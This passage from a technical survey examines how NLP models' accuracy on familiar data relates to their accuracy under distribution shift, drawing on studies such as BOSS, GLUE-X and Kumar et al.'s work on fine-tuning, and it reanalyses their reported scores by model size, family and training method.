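Across 204 image models, most robustness methods did little or nothing to raise accuracy on naturally shifted data beyond what a model's score on familiar data would predict. Training on much more varied data was the main exception, but it raised several of the best models only 1 or 2 points above the prediction, and one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it.

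Text models with similar scores on familiar data can have very different scores on unfamiliar data. In Liu and Ritter's test of models that find names in text, a network from 2016 and BERT-large scored within a point of each other on news from 1996, but 17 points apart on news from 2020.

### The BOSS experiment

Yuan and colleagues looked for such lines in the five BOSS tasks. They needed models with a wide range of ID scores, so they varied four things:

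1. **Model size.** They used the small, base and large versions of DeBERTa for named entity recognition (NER) and of T5 for the other tasks.
2. **Training steps.** They tested models after every tenth of the first pass over the training data, and then after each full pass.
3. **Training examples.** They trained on random samples of different sizes, five times for each size.
4. **Tuned weights.** They froze the pretrained network and trained only small added modules. For question answering, they instead trained a few vectors placed before the input, because even very small modules had already given high scores.

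They found three main patterns.

| Task | OOD score as the ID score rises | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, NER, toxicity (except AdvCivil, where it falls) | Rises in a straight line | What the model learns about the task carries over |
| Question answering | Rises slowly, then faster | The model learns shortcuts first and the task later |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Falls, then rises | Middling models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, and better ones learn to ignore them |

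Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, but give no rule for choosing them. The plots are therefore better evidence of the overall shapes than of how closely models follow them. The plots also use plain percentages instead of probits, which affects the shapes.

### Straight lines

The straight lines for NER start with models that have learned almost nothing and score close to zero on every dataset. Some upward trend is almost inevitable over such a wide range, and it doesn't show that if one good model scores higher than another on Wikipedia, it will also score higher on tweets.

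Most of the lines rise by less than one point for each point of ID score, so the source drop grows as models improve. This doesn't necessarily mean that better models are less robust, because the relative drop can stay the same. For example, the fully trained NER model scores 79.9 on Few-NERD and 45.5 on WNUT. If the line ran straight from zero to that point, a model that scored 40 on Few-NERD would score about 23 on WNUT. The source drop would be 17 points for the weaker model and 34 for the stronger one, but the relative drop would be 43% for both.

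Each sentiment plot contains two straight lines. The flatter one starts at about 60% on Amazon and consists mainly of results for T5-small, while the steeper one starts at about 85% and fits T5-base and T5-large. The Amazon test data may explain the steeper line. T5-3B scored 84.6% on it before any fine-tuning, apparently by labelling nearly every review positive. If the other T5 models start the same way, learning to recognise negative and neutral reviews can raise their scores only a little on Amazon, but much more on datasets with more balanced labels.

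### Lines that steepen

The bend in the question-answering results could come from the choice of scale. Suppose the true relation is a straight line on Miller and colleagues' probit scale, with a = 1 and b chosen so that the line passes through the fully trained model's score. The first two rows below are calculated on that assumption, and the last row gives the real scores.

| F1 on SQuAD | SearchQA | AdvQA | NewsQA |
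|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 80 | 17 | 27 | 38 |
| 93.1 | 37.5 | 51.2 | 63.8 |

On linear axes, the AdvQA score rises by about 0.7 points per SQuAD point at first and by 1.8 points once the SQuAD score passes 80, although the underlying relation stays the same. The calculated curve bends most sharply for SearchQA and least for NewsQA, the same order that Yuan and colleagues report in their own plots.

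Models may still learn shortcuts first, as Tu and colleagues' experiments on word overlap suggest, but the bend is weak evidence that they do. Plotting the same scores on a probit scale would show whether any bend remains.

### The V shape in natural language inference

Changing the scale can't turn a rising line into a V, because it never changes which of two scores is higher. But the V for ANLI is small, with all the scores in that plot between about 28% and 38%. Guessing would give 33%. With 3,200 test examples, a model that guessed would usually score within 1.6 points of 33%, so the lowest scores are probably not due to chance. Still, because the whole pattern covers only ten points, removing a few outliers could noticeably change its shape.

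ANLI's writers wrote examples to fool earlier models, so a model with similar weaknesses can score below chance, while a stronger one may do better. Taori and colleagues saw a related pattern in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. The way a test set was selected can therefore produce a sharp bend in the relationship between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data.

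On ContractNLI, the V may partly reflect which label a model prefers. The scores in that plot run from about 10% to 45%. Always answering "contradiction" would score 10.5% and always answering "entailment" 46.3%, so label preference alone could produce nearly the whole range. For example, when T5-3B was fine-tuned on a few examples, its MNLI score stayed close to guessing (35.4% before, 33.2% after), but its ContractNLI score fell from 46.3% to 11.2%. The same training raised its WANLI score by 10 points, so a change in preferred labels can move scores in either direction.

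Yuan and colleagues base their own explanation on a pattern in larger language models, where medium-sized models sometimes do worse than small ones because they are just capable enough to solve an easier, distracting task. In NLI, the easier task would be spotting word overlap. They could test this by plotting accuracy separately for pairs where overlap suggests the wrong label. If overlap is the cause, the V should be deep for those pairs and absent for the rest. Counting how often each model gives each label would show how much of the V comes instead from models favoring certain labels.

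### The GLUE-X correlations

GLUE-X compares 19 pretrained models after full fine-tuning. In most tasks, Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. Untrained models can't have created this trend, since every model was fully fine-tuned. They describe the relation as inverse for MRPC, in which models judge whether two news sentences are paraphrases, and suggest that limited test data might be the reason.

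The paper's published scores don't show an inverse relation between ID and OOD performance. Across the 19 models, the correlation between ID and OOD scores is +0.60 for MRPC and +0.71 for QQP, a set of paired Quora questions, although the paper calls both correlations "extremely weak". For MNLI the correlation is +0.98, partly because some of the new test data comes from other genres of MNLI itself.

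Even with a correlation of 0.60, the model that scores higher on familiar data can be the worse one on unfamiliar data. RoBERTa-large beat T5-small by 3 points on the original MRPC test (92.4 to 89.1), but T5-small was 6 points better on the new data, which came from Quora questions and tweets (71.6 to 65.2).

### How the relation can reverse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that whether a better score on familiar data goes with a better or worse score on new data depends on how much the two differ. As an invented example, suppose a general rule labels 80% of texts correctly in any dataset, while a shortcut labels 90% correctly in familiar data, 85% in new dataset A and 40% in new dataset B. A model that relied on the shortcut instead of the rule would score higher on familiar data and on A, but lower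 on B.

| Share of texts labelled by the shortcut | Familiar data | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 82.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% | 40% |

For the same three models, better scores on familiar data go with better scores on unfamiliar data in dataset A, but with worse ones in dataset B. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a feature that is unreliable in the unfamiliar data can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on unfamiliar data.

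They also think that earlier studies missed falling lines because they compared too narrow a range of models. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, using the hospital images on which Miller and colleagues had found no line. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy on the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained the longest.

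Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets, two of which contain text. One text task was to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, with test papers from a different period. The other was to detect toxicity in Civil Comments, where they compared overall accuracy with accuracy on the group of comments the model classified least accurately. In both tasks, the highest ID score and the highest OOD score often came at different points in training. The text experiments used BERT-tiny, a very small encoder, so larger models might behave differently. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse patterns are.

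Using scores on familiar data to decide when to stop training or which models to keep is risky. If models that score higher on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data, the developer will unknowingly discard the models that would do best on new data.

### Does success on one new dataset predict success on another?

A developer might instead choose a model by its score on one shifted dataset, hoping the result carries over to others. Boglioni and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with eight NLI datasets. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, an open model family from 2022, and three sizes of OLMo 2, a newer one, on either MNLI or SNLI. They tested each model on all eight datasets repeatedly during training.

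Scores on two new datasets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated partial correlations:

1. For each new dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts the model's score from its ID score at the same point in training.
2. They subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. What remains, the residual, is much like effective robustness, but with a baseline that comes from training runs of a single model.
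3. They calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of new datasets.

If the curves predict 60% on HANS and 65% on ANLI at some point in training, and the model scores 63% and 68%, both residuals are +3 points. The partial correlation is positive if the residuals usually rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations between datasets. The same pair of datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made no clear difference.

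The final scores also show how much the choice of test set matters. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs of the largest model in each family after training on MNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
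| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

OPT and OLMo 2 score within 2 points of each other on MNLI, but which model does better on the other datasets depends on the dataset. OPT is 21 points ahead on SciTail, and OLMo 2 is 15 to 18 points ahead on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS.

The partial correlations are weaker evidence than this table. When trained on MNLI, all four sizes of OPT averaged within 4 points of guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. Their residuals on those datasets are probably mostly noise, so there is no reason to expect consistent correlations between them. OLMo 2 13B reached only 61% on MNLI itself. The largest OLMo 2 model learned more, but its MNLI accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across three runs.

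Boglioni and colleagues also trained on at most 128 examples, while the full MNLI training set has 392,702. Exceptions to the word overlap rule are so rare in MNLI that, by Tu and colleagues' count, only about a fifth of random samples of 128 pairs would contain any. Models trained on the full set can learn from these exceptions, so their scores on HANS and PAWS might be related in a way that wouldn't appear with such small samples. The experiment also left out the neutral label and covered only NLI, and the researchers could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. A stronger test would repeat the calculation with fully trained models, and only on datasets where they clearly beat guessing.

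## Do model family and size matter?

Pretraining makes the clearest difference. On most large shifts in data, pretrained models hold up far better than earlier networks. Larger pretrained models usually score higher on new data than smaller ones, but the gap between their scores on familiar and new data often barely shrinks with size. The choice of family, such as BERT or RoBERTa, matters about as much as a threefold difference in size.

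### Pretrained models and earlier ones

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretrained encoders with older models, including bag-of-words models, LSTMs and convolutional networks. A bag-of-words model represents a text by the words it contains, ignoring their order. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, updating a memory at each step. A convolutional network detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. The LSTMs and convolutional networks started from word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

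The table shows three of the shifts, with the score on familiar data followed by the score on new data. In the first two, models rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The third uses sentiment analysis, and the score is accuracy.

| Model | Image captions → video captions | Headlines → news sentences | IMDb → SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
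| Bag of words | 39.7 → 4.4 | 26.8 → 10.1 | 85.9 → 78.3 |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 75.7 → 38.3 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 89.9 → 63.7 |
| Convolutional (word2vec) | 81.8 → 62.0 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 91.0 → 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 → 89.5 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 |
| BERT-large | 92.8 → 90.5 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2 → 94.3 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 94.3 → 91.0 |

The LSTM's score fell by half when the captions described videos instead of photographs, while RoBERTa's did not fall. On news sentences, the LSTM's ratings had no relation to human ratings.

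Part of this gap may come from how the models compare sentences. The older networks encoded each sentence separately as a vector and then computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors, while BERT reads both sentences together and can match words in one with words in the other. This difference doesn't arise in sentiment analysis, where each example has only one text, yet the pretrained models still did better. The convolutional network was within a point of BERT-base on IMDb but nearly 5 points behind it on SST-2.

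Older networks can hold up as well as newer ones when the shift is mild. When models were trained on Yelp reviews of one cuisine and tested on reviews of another, the LSTM lost 0.8 points on average and RoBERTa lost 0.9, although RoBERTa was more accurate throughout.

The advantage of pretrained models more likely comes from what they learn in pretraining than from the amount of text. BERT learns during pretraining how words combine, whereas an LSTM with fixed word vectors has to learn this from the labelled examples alone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe's vectors come from about 840 billion tokens and BERT's pretraining from about 3 billion, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

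Pretrained models are also better at recognising unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave sentiment classifiers text from five other datasets and treated low confidence as a sign that a text was unfamiliar. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, then counted the ordinary film reviews that each model flagged by mistake. On average, this was 92% of the reviews for the LSTM, 31% for BERT-large and 43% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa did worse than BERT-large on this measure, even though it was better at classifying unfamiliar text.

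### Wrong labels in the training data

Pretrained models may have less of an advantage when many training labels are wrong. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) trained ten of the same kinds of model on SST-2 and IMDb with some of the training labels flipped, but left the test labels correct. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the best pretrained model fell from 94% to 80%, while the best LSTM fell from 86% to 83%.

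The paper's other results are less clear. In a separate table of each model's maximum accuracy, RoBERTa and BERT-large still reach 88% to 89% with 30% of the labels flipped. This may be because pretrained models learn the right pattern before they memorise the wrong labels, so stopping training at the best moment avoids much of the damage.

Mishra and colleagues also use a measure of robustness that favours weak models. For noise levels up to 50%, it divides the change in the share of wrong labels by the change in accuracy, so a program that always gave the same answer would get an infinite score. The top model by this measure simply averages word2vec vectors. Its accuracy stayed at about 81%, but RoBERTa was more accurate than that even with 30% of the labels flipped.

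Lighter noise did little harm. Flipping 90% of the labels in a two-label task is the same as flipping 10% and swapping the labels' names. At that level, the best pretrained model scored 94.0%, almost as high as with clean labels. The test reviews also came from the same sources as the training reviews, so the experiment tests tolerance of bad labels and is not evidence against pretrained models on unfamiliar text.

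### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT-base, has 66 million weights instead of about 110 million. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, based partly on a test in which models trained on questions about CNN articles answered questions about *Daily Mail* articles. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for BERT-base.

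In the opposite direction, however, DistilBERT gained 7.2 points and BERT-base gained 3.6. The *Daily Mail* questions were harder for both models, and each lost an average of 1.5 points across the two directions. This test provides no evidence that distillation makes a model less robust.

DistilBERT's other results are mixed. It lost between 1 and 2 points when the MNLI genre changed, slightly more than BERT-base. Across Yelp cuisines it gained half a point on average, while BERT-base lost 0.8. In GLUE-X, it scored about 2 points below BERT-base on both the original data and the new data. Most of the accuracy lost through distillation seems to be lost on familiar data too, where a developer would see it.

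### Family and size in GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models for GLUE-X and suggested that model type could matter more than size, citing T5, whose relative drop changes little between sizes. ELECTRA does not fit this pattern, as the next table shows. The rows without the grammar task are calculated from the published scores.

| Relative drop | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all eight tasks | 18.6% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
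| T5, without grammar | 14.4% | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| ELECTRA, all eight tasks | 20.2% | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| ELECTRA, without grammar | 16.0% | 15.6% | 12.5% |

With all eight tasks included, ELECTRA-base appears less robust than ELECTRA-small, which has an eighth as many weights. This is due to the grammar task, where ELECTRA-base scored 11 points higher on the original data but about a point lower on the new exam items, so its score fell about 12 points more. Without that task, the relative drop shrinks with every increase in size, both in these two families and in the five others that Yang and colleagues tested at more than one size.

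Six families have one model with 109 to 139 million weights and another with 334 to 406 million, which allows a direct comparison of family and size.

| Family | Relative drop, smaller model | Relative drop, larger model | Score on new data, smaller model | Score on new data, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 21.1% | 16.3% | 67.8 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa | 19.4% | 18.5% | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| BART | 20.7% | 19.2% | 65.9 | 70.4 |
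| XLNet | 21.5% | 19.7% | 64.6 | 69.7 |
| BERT | 21.9% | 21.0% | 64.1 | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 | 22.9% | 20.5% | 61.2 | 65.0 |

The larger model in a family scores an average of 4.2 points higher on new data than the smaller one. Models of the same size from different families differ by an average of 3.3 points among the smaller models and 4.4 among the larger ones. The larger model's relative drop is 2.1 percentage points lower on average, and the relative drops of same-size models from different families differ by 1.4 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on size. These results don't support the claim that family matters more than size, at least when the difference in size is threefold.

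A small model from a good family can still outperform a much larger one. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million weights, scored 2 points higher on the new data than GPT-2-large, which has 774 million weights and scored 66.5.

Yang and colleagues also write that ALBERT-base, with only 12 million weights, did better on new data than BERT-large, GPT-2-medium and XLNet-base. Their table supports this for GPT-2-medium and XLNet-base, but BERT-large scored half a point higher than ALBERT-base (65.8 to 65.3). ALBERT-base came this close with less than 4% of BERT-large's weights, but it reuses the same weights in every layer, so its number of weights understates how much computation it does.

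### The role of pretraining text

RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on much more text. In GLUE-X, it outscored BERT on new data by 4.6 points at the smaller size and 5.8 at the larger. RoBERTa-base also outscored BERT-large by 3 points, although it has about a third as many weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also found RoBERTa more robust than BERT-large and attributed this to larger and more diverse pretraining data.

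This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the amount of text from its diversity. RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, which may account for some of the gain. A difference between two families can therefore come from the network design, the pretraining text or the training procedure.

The same problem affects comparisons of size. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only the large version of RoBERTa, which differs from BERT-base in both size and pretraining text. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large avoids this problem because both were pretrained on the same text.

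### Larger models on other shifts

Calderon and colleagues found that larger models in the same family did better on both familiar and new domains. Larger models' scores also tended to drop less from familiar to new domains, especially in classification tasks. The table gives the study's F1 scores for RoBERTa-base (125 million weights) and RoBERTa-large (355 million).

| Task | Measure | Base | Large |
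|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Average score on new domains | 83.1 | 87.8 |
| | Average drop | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| | Worst target drop | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment | Average score on new domains | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| | Average drop | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| | Worst target drop | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Question answering | Average score on new domains | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| | Average drop | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| | Worst target drop | 5.0 | 2.5 |

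The larger model helped most in natural language inference (NLI) and question answering. In sentiment analysis, it hardly changed the average performance drop and did not improve performance on the worst shift.

Larger models also lost less performance under one kind of label shift. In the question-answering data, a fifth of the questions in every domain have no answer in the passage. Calderon and colleagues built a version in which this share varied from 5% to 40% between domains. On that version, the worst target drop was 24.4 points for RoBERTa-base and 10.6 for RoBERTa-large.

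Models with more weights did not always score higher. On new question-answering domains, DeBERTa-XS (70 million weights in 12 layers) scored about a point higher than DeBERTa-small (142 million weights in 6 layers). DeBERTa-large scored 4 points below DeBERTa-base on these domains, but this may be due to an unlucky training run, since it scored a point higher than base in the version where the share of unanswerable questions varied.

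Yuan and colleagues tested a larger increase in size on BOSS by fine-tuning T5-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, on the full training data. The paper is inconsistent about whether the comparison models are T5-base or T5-large. T5-3B is about 13 times as large as T5-base and about 4 times as large as T5-large. The table leaves out named entity recognition (NER), where the output format hurt T5-3B's performance.

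| Task | Familiar data | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 → 90.6 | DynaSent 47.4 → 51.1, SemEval 49.9 → 50.9, SST 75.2 → 74.1 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments 88.6 → 86.3 | AdvCivil 50.7 → 60.8, Implicit Hate 62.3 → 63.1, ToxiGen 65.7 → 70.6 |
| NLI | MNLI 89.4 → 90.6 | ANLI 36.2 → 46.0, ContractNLI 37.1 → 44.6, WANLI 63.3 → 65.2 |
| Question answering | SQuAD 93.1 → 94.4 | AdvQA 51.2 → 57.5, NewsQA 63.8 → 66.4, SearchQA 37.5 → 34.8 |

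The larger model scored no better than the smaller one on familiar data, on average, but it scored an average of 3.7 points higher on the new datasets and did better on 10 of the 12. A developer who compared the models only on familiar data would have missed this advantage.

Two of the largest gains are doubtful. T5-3B did 10 points better on AdvCivil but 2 points worse on Civil Comments, as would happen if it flagged more comments as toxic. Its 44.6% on ContractNLI is still below the 46.3% that always answering "entailment" would score. Without these two datasets, the average gain is 2.7 points.

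The gain of nearly 10 points on ANLI is more convincing, because it takes the model well above guessing. But a larger model probably shares fewer of the weaknesses that ANLI's examples target, so the gain may overstate how much size helps on ordinary text.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger models are not necessarily more robust, which seems to conflict with the later results. They based this conclusion on the gap in performance between familiar and new data. When a larger model improves equally on both, the gap stays the same, even though the model makes fewer mistakes on the new data.

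In GLUE-X, larger models often score higher on new data but lose almost as many points from their source scores as smaller ones. RoBERTa-large scored 2.9 points higher on new data than RoBERTa-base, but its drop from source data was only 0.3 points smaller (16.2 versus 16.5). The relative drop makes the larger model look somewhat better because it divides a similar loss by a higher starting score. The effect is clearer in T5, whose small and large versions both lost 14.9 points, a relative drop of 18.6% for the small version and 17.0% for the large one.

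The choice of family matters too. In the GLUE-X comparison above, BERT gained less from size than any other family. Hendrycks and colleagues compared sizes of BERT and ALBERT, and in their experiments outside the Yelp reviews, BERT-large still scored higher than BERT-base on new data in 8 of 10 shifts. It scored 1 and 6 points lower in the two shifts between headlines and news sentences.

How much a larger model can help also depends on the shift. When only the topic of a Wikipedia passage changes, a base model loses less than a point, so a larger model has almost no drop to reduce. There is far more room for improvement on ANLI.

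### Encoders and text-to-text models of similar size

Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between generative models, such as T5 and BART, and models built for classification. Whether one type appears slightly better depends on how we match their sizes.

BART is the text-to-text model closest to the encoders in total number of weights. On the new data, it scored below RoBERTa at both sizes, by 2.8 and 1.2 points, but above BERT at both. The choice between RoBERTa and BERT therefore makes more difference than the choice between BART and either of them.

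T5 compares better with other models if we match them only on the layers that read the input. A text-to-text model like T5 has one stack of layers for reading the input and another for writing the output. T5-base has 12 layers in each stack, and RoBERTa-base has 12 in total. Matched this way, T5 was about a point ahead of RoBERTa at both sizes, but T5-large was still 1.8 points behind ELECTRA-large, which has less than half as many weights.

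These results give no good reason to prefer one model type for its robustness in classification. Calderon and colleagues used encoders for classification and question answering but T5 and BART for writing tasks, so their results can't show whether one type is more robust than the other.

### Newer encoders

DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT are two of the main successors to BERT and RoBERTa. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak, describes how they differ. DeBERTaV3 is pretrained like ELECTRA, with a helper network that replaces some words in a text and a main network that learns to tell which are original. ModernBERT's developers pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly English, and designed it to handle inputs of up to 8,192 tokens.

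In 2023, Calderon and colleagues tested DeBERTaV3 on natural shifts. The large version scored about a point higher than RoBERTa-large on new domains in sentiment analysis and NLI, and its worst target drop in sentiment analysis was about half that of RoBERTa-large. In question answering, it scored 8 points lower than RoBERTa-large on new domains, but it was equally far behind on familiar ones.

ModernBERT's developers reported better benchmark results than DeBERTaV3's, but the improvement could have come from either ModernBERT's design or the larger amount of text it was trained on. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) separated these effects by pretraining both designs on the same data. DeBERTaV3 did better overall and learned more from the same number of training examples, while ModernBERT still improved on BERT and RoBERTa. These are overall benchmark results, so they don't show which design's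 performance drops less on unfamiliar text.

*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) tests this more directly. It measures how well models translate sentences into logical formulas when the sentences have structures missing from the training data, such as more deeply nested clauses. This shift is artificial and demanding, and the models might rank differently after a change of topic or website. Each score is the share of formulas a model got exactly right, averaged over ten training runs.

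| Encoder | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.9 | – |
| RoBERTa | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| ModernBERT | 79.9 | 69.8 |
| ELECTRA | – | 69.9 |
| DeBERTaV3 | – | 90.7 |

ModernBERT-large scored 10 points below ModernBERT-base, too large a gap to be chance variation between runs. ELECTRA-large scored below BERT-base, even though it was the best fine-tuned model in GLUE-X. DeBERTaV3-large scored far above ELECTRA-large. Both use the same pretraining method, so that method alone can't explain DeBERTaV3-large's success.

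Even DeBERTaV3-large was unreliable on some structures. On nested clauses, it averaged 81.9%, compared with 18.8% for BERT-base, but its scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs. On sentences whose subject contains a relative clause, it scored 52.0%, about 10 points below BERT-base.

Two recent studies used DeBERTa to detect text written by language models, with different results. *HACo-Det* (2025) looked for the machine-written parts of texts that people and models wrote together. DeBERTa did better than RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA, and showed no marked weakness on unfamiliar data.

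*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) combined DeBERTaV3-base with 30 measured linguistic features. The detector averaged 99.6% accuracy across human and machine text from its training source, but 86.0% on a collection covering eight text generators. In that collection, it caught 99.8% of the ChatGPT text but only 73.5% of the text from Dolly, an open model. It also misclassified 19% of the human texts as machine-written, compared with less than 1% for text from its training source. A recent encoder can still lose a lot of accuracy when both the writers and the generators change.

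## Does the way a model is fine-tuned change its robustness?

For text, the fine-tuning method usually matters less than the choice of pretrained model. Most methods designed for robustness change accuracy on new datasets by no more than a point or two, and some lower it. In image classification, by contrast, changing the order of training raised accuracy on new data by nearly 10 points on average.

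### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

The image result comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares standard fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the output layer. It gives a four-step argument for why standard fine-tuning can do worse on new data.

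1. The pretrained network turns each input into features, the numbers that the output layer reads. The output layer starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor.
2. These errors cause large updates. Standard fine-tuning changes all the weights at once, so some of the correction goes into the pretrained network, even if its features were good and only the output layer needed to change.
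3. The updates change the features mainly for inputs that resemble the training data.
4. The output layer adapts to the changed features. On unfamiliar inputs it still receives something closer to the old features, which it no longer fits.

An invented example shows the effect. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained network computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight v, which should be 2. In all the training data, x₂ is zero.

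Linear probing finds v = 2, which makes the model correct on all inputs. Standard fine-tuning can also change b, the network's weight on x₁, so the model computes v(bx₁ + x₂). The network's weight on x₂ never changes, because x₂ is always zero in training. Any values with vb = 2 fit the training data. If the training steps are very small, v² and b² grow by the same amount, so a model that starts at v = 0.5 and b = 1 ends at about v = 1.29 and b = 1.55. It then computes 2x₁ + 1.29x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but gives 1.29 instead of 2 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

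Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the output layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then train all the weights. In the example, the first stage reaches v = 2, so the second has no error to correct and leaves b unchanged. In a real network some error remains, but the updates to the pretrained weights are much smaller. The first stage takes little compute, so the whole procedure needs about as much as standard fine-tuning.

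The table shows average accuracy for ten shifts between image datasets.

| Training method | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| All weights (standard) | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Most of the advantage of training only the output layer comes from three of the ten distribution shifts. On the other seven, it beat standard fine-tuning by an average of about 1 point. Standard fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely copy the original data.

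Stopping fine-tuning earlier doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used the new data itself to choose the stopping point and learning rate, but standard fine-tuning still reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

Their measurements of the features support two-stage training better than they support the theory. The theory relies on standard fine-tuning moving the features of familiar and new images by different distances, but on a set of animal photographs the average distances were close, at 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for new ones. Two-stage training moved both by only about 0.001.

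### Two-stage training on text

In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues compared the same three methods on text by training RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Training only the output layer gave the lowest accuracy on both familiar and new data. Two-stage training did slightly better than standard fine-tuning.

They suggest that freezing the features hurts more in language tasks because the tasks are more complex. The result is also compatible with the theory, which assumes that the pretrained features already contain what the task needs. RoBERTa's features probably have to change for NLI, because predicting hidden words provides little direct training in judging whether one sentence implies another. The shifts were also fairly mild, since the new data included other MNLI genres and the similar SNLI dataset. The comparison covers only one model and one task.

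In a second test, Kim, Mao and colleagues (*ROAST*, 2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the SST-2 film reviews with 14 methods, including their own, and tested the resulting models on five other sentiment datasets and a collection of adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | SST-2 | Five new datasets | Adversarial examples |
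|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.29 | 91.79 | 66.30 |
| Two-stage | 96.33 | 91.85 | 72.48 |
| Random word removal | 96.44 | 89.95 | 69.46 |
| FreeLB (adversarial training) | 96.33 | 91.94 | 70.06 |
| Updating only some weights | 96.56 | 91.75 | 69.54 |
| Penalty for leaving the pretrained weights | 96.60 | 92.15 | 70.86 |
| ROAST | 96.87 | 92.38 | 72.57 |

Two-stage training gained 0.06 points on the five new datasets, less than the variation between runs. It gained 6 points on the adversarial examples, but standard fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because Kim and colleagues created some of them by changing words until ordinary fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models made mistakes. This may be partly why 12 of the 13 alternatives beat standard fine-tuning on the adversarial examples.

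Kim and colleagues' method, ROAST, trains on slightly altered inputs and mainly updates the weights that matter most for the task. In sentiment analysis, they report an average relative improvement of 18.39% across five measures, including how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well it recognises unfamiliar text. They calculate the relative improvement on each measure by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. Accuracy on the new datasets rose by 0.6 points, which was 7% of the possible gain and the smallest relative improvement of the five.

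### Five robustness methods

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on BOSS. Two change the training inputs, two change the loss, and the fifth trains a second model to learn a shortcut so that the main model relies on it less.

Easy data augmentation (EDA) creates extra examples by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. Each altered text keeps its original label. This is meant to stop the model from relying on exact wording.

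FreeLB also alters the inputs, but it looks for changes that are hard for the current model. It takes the vectors that represent the tokens, works out which small change to them would raise the loss most, and trains the model to give the right label anyway. In symbols, it tries to minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x stands for the token vectors, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The altered vectors need not match any real words. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) explains that methods of this kind search among token vectors because finding the worst-case input is otherwise computationally expensive for language models.

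Focal loss makes training concentrate on examples the model finds difficult. If p is the probability the model gives the correct label, the usual loss is −log p, and focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log p

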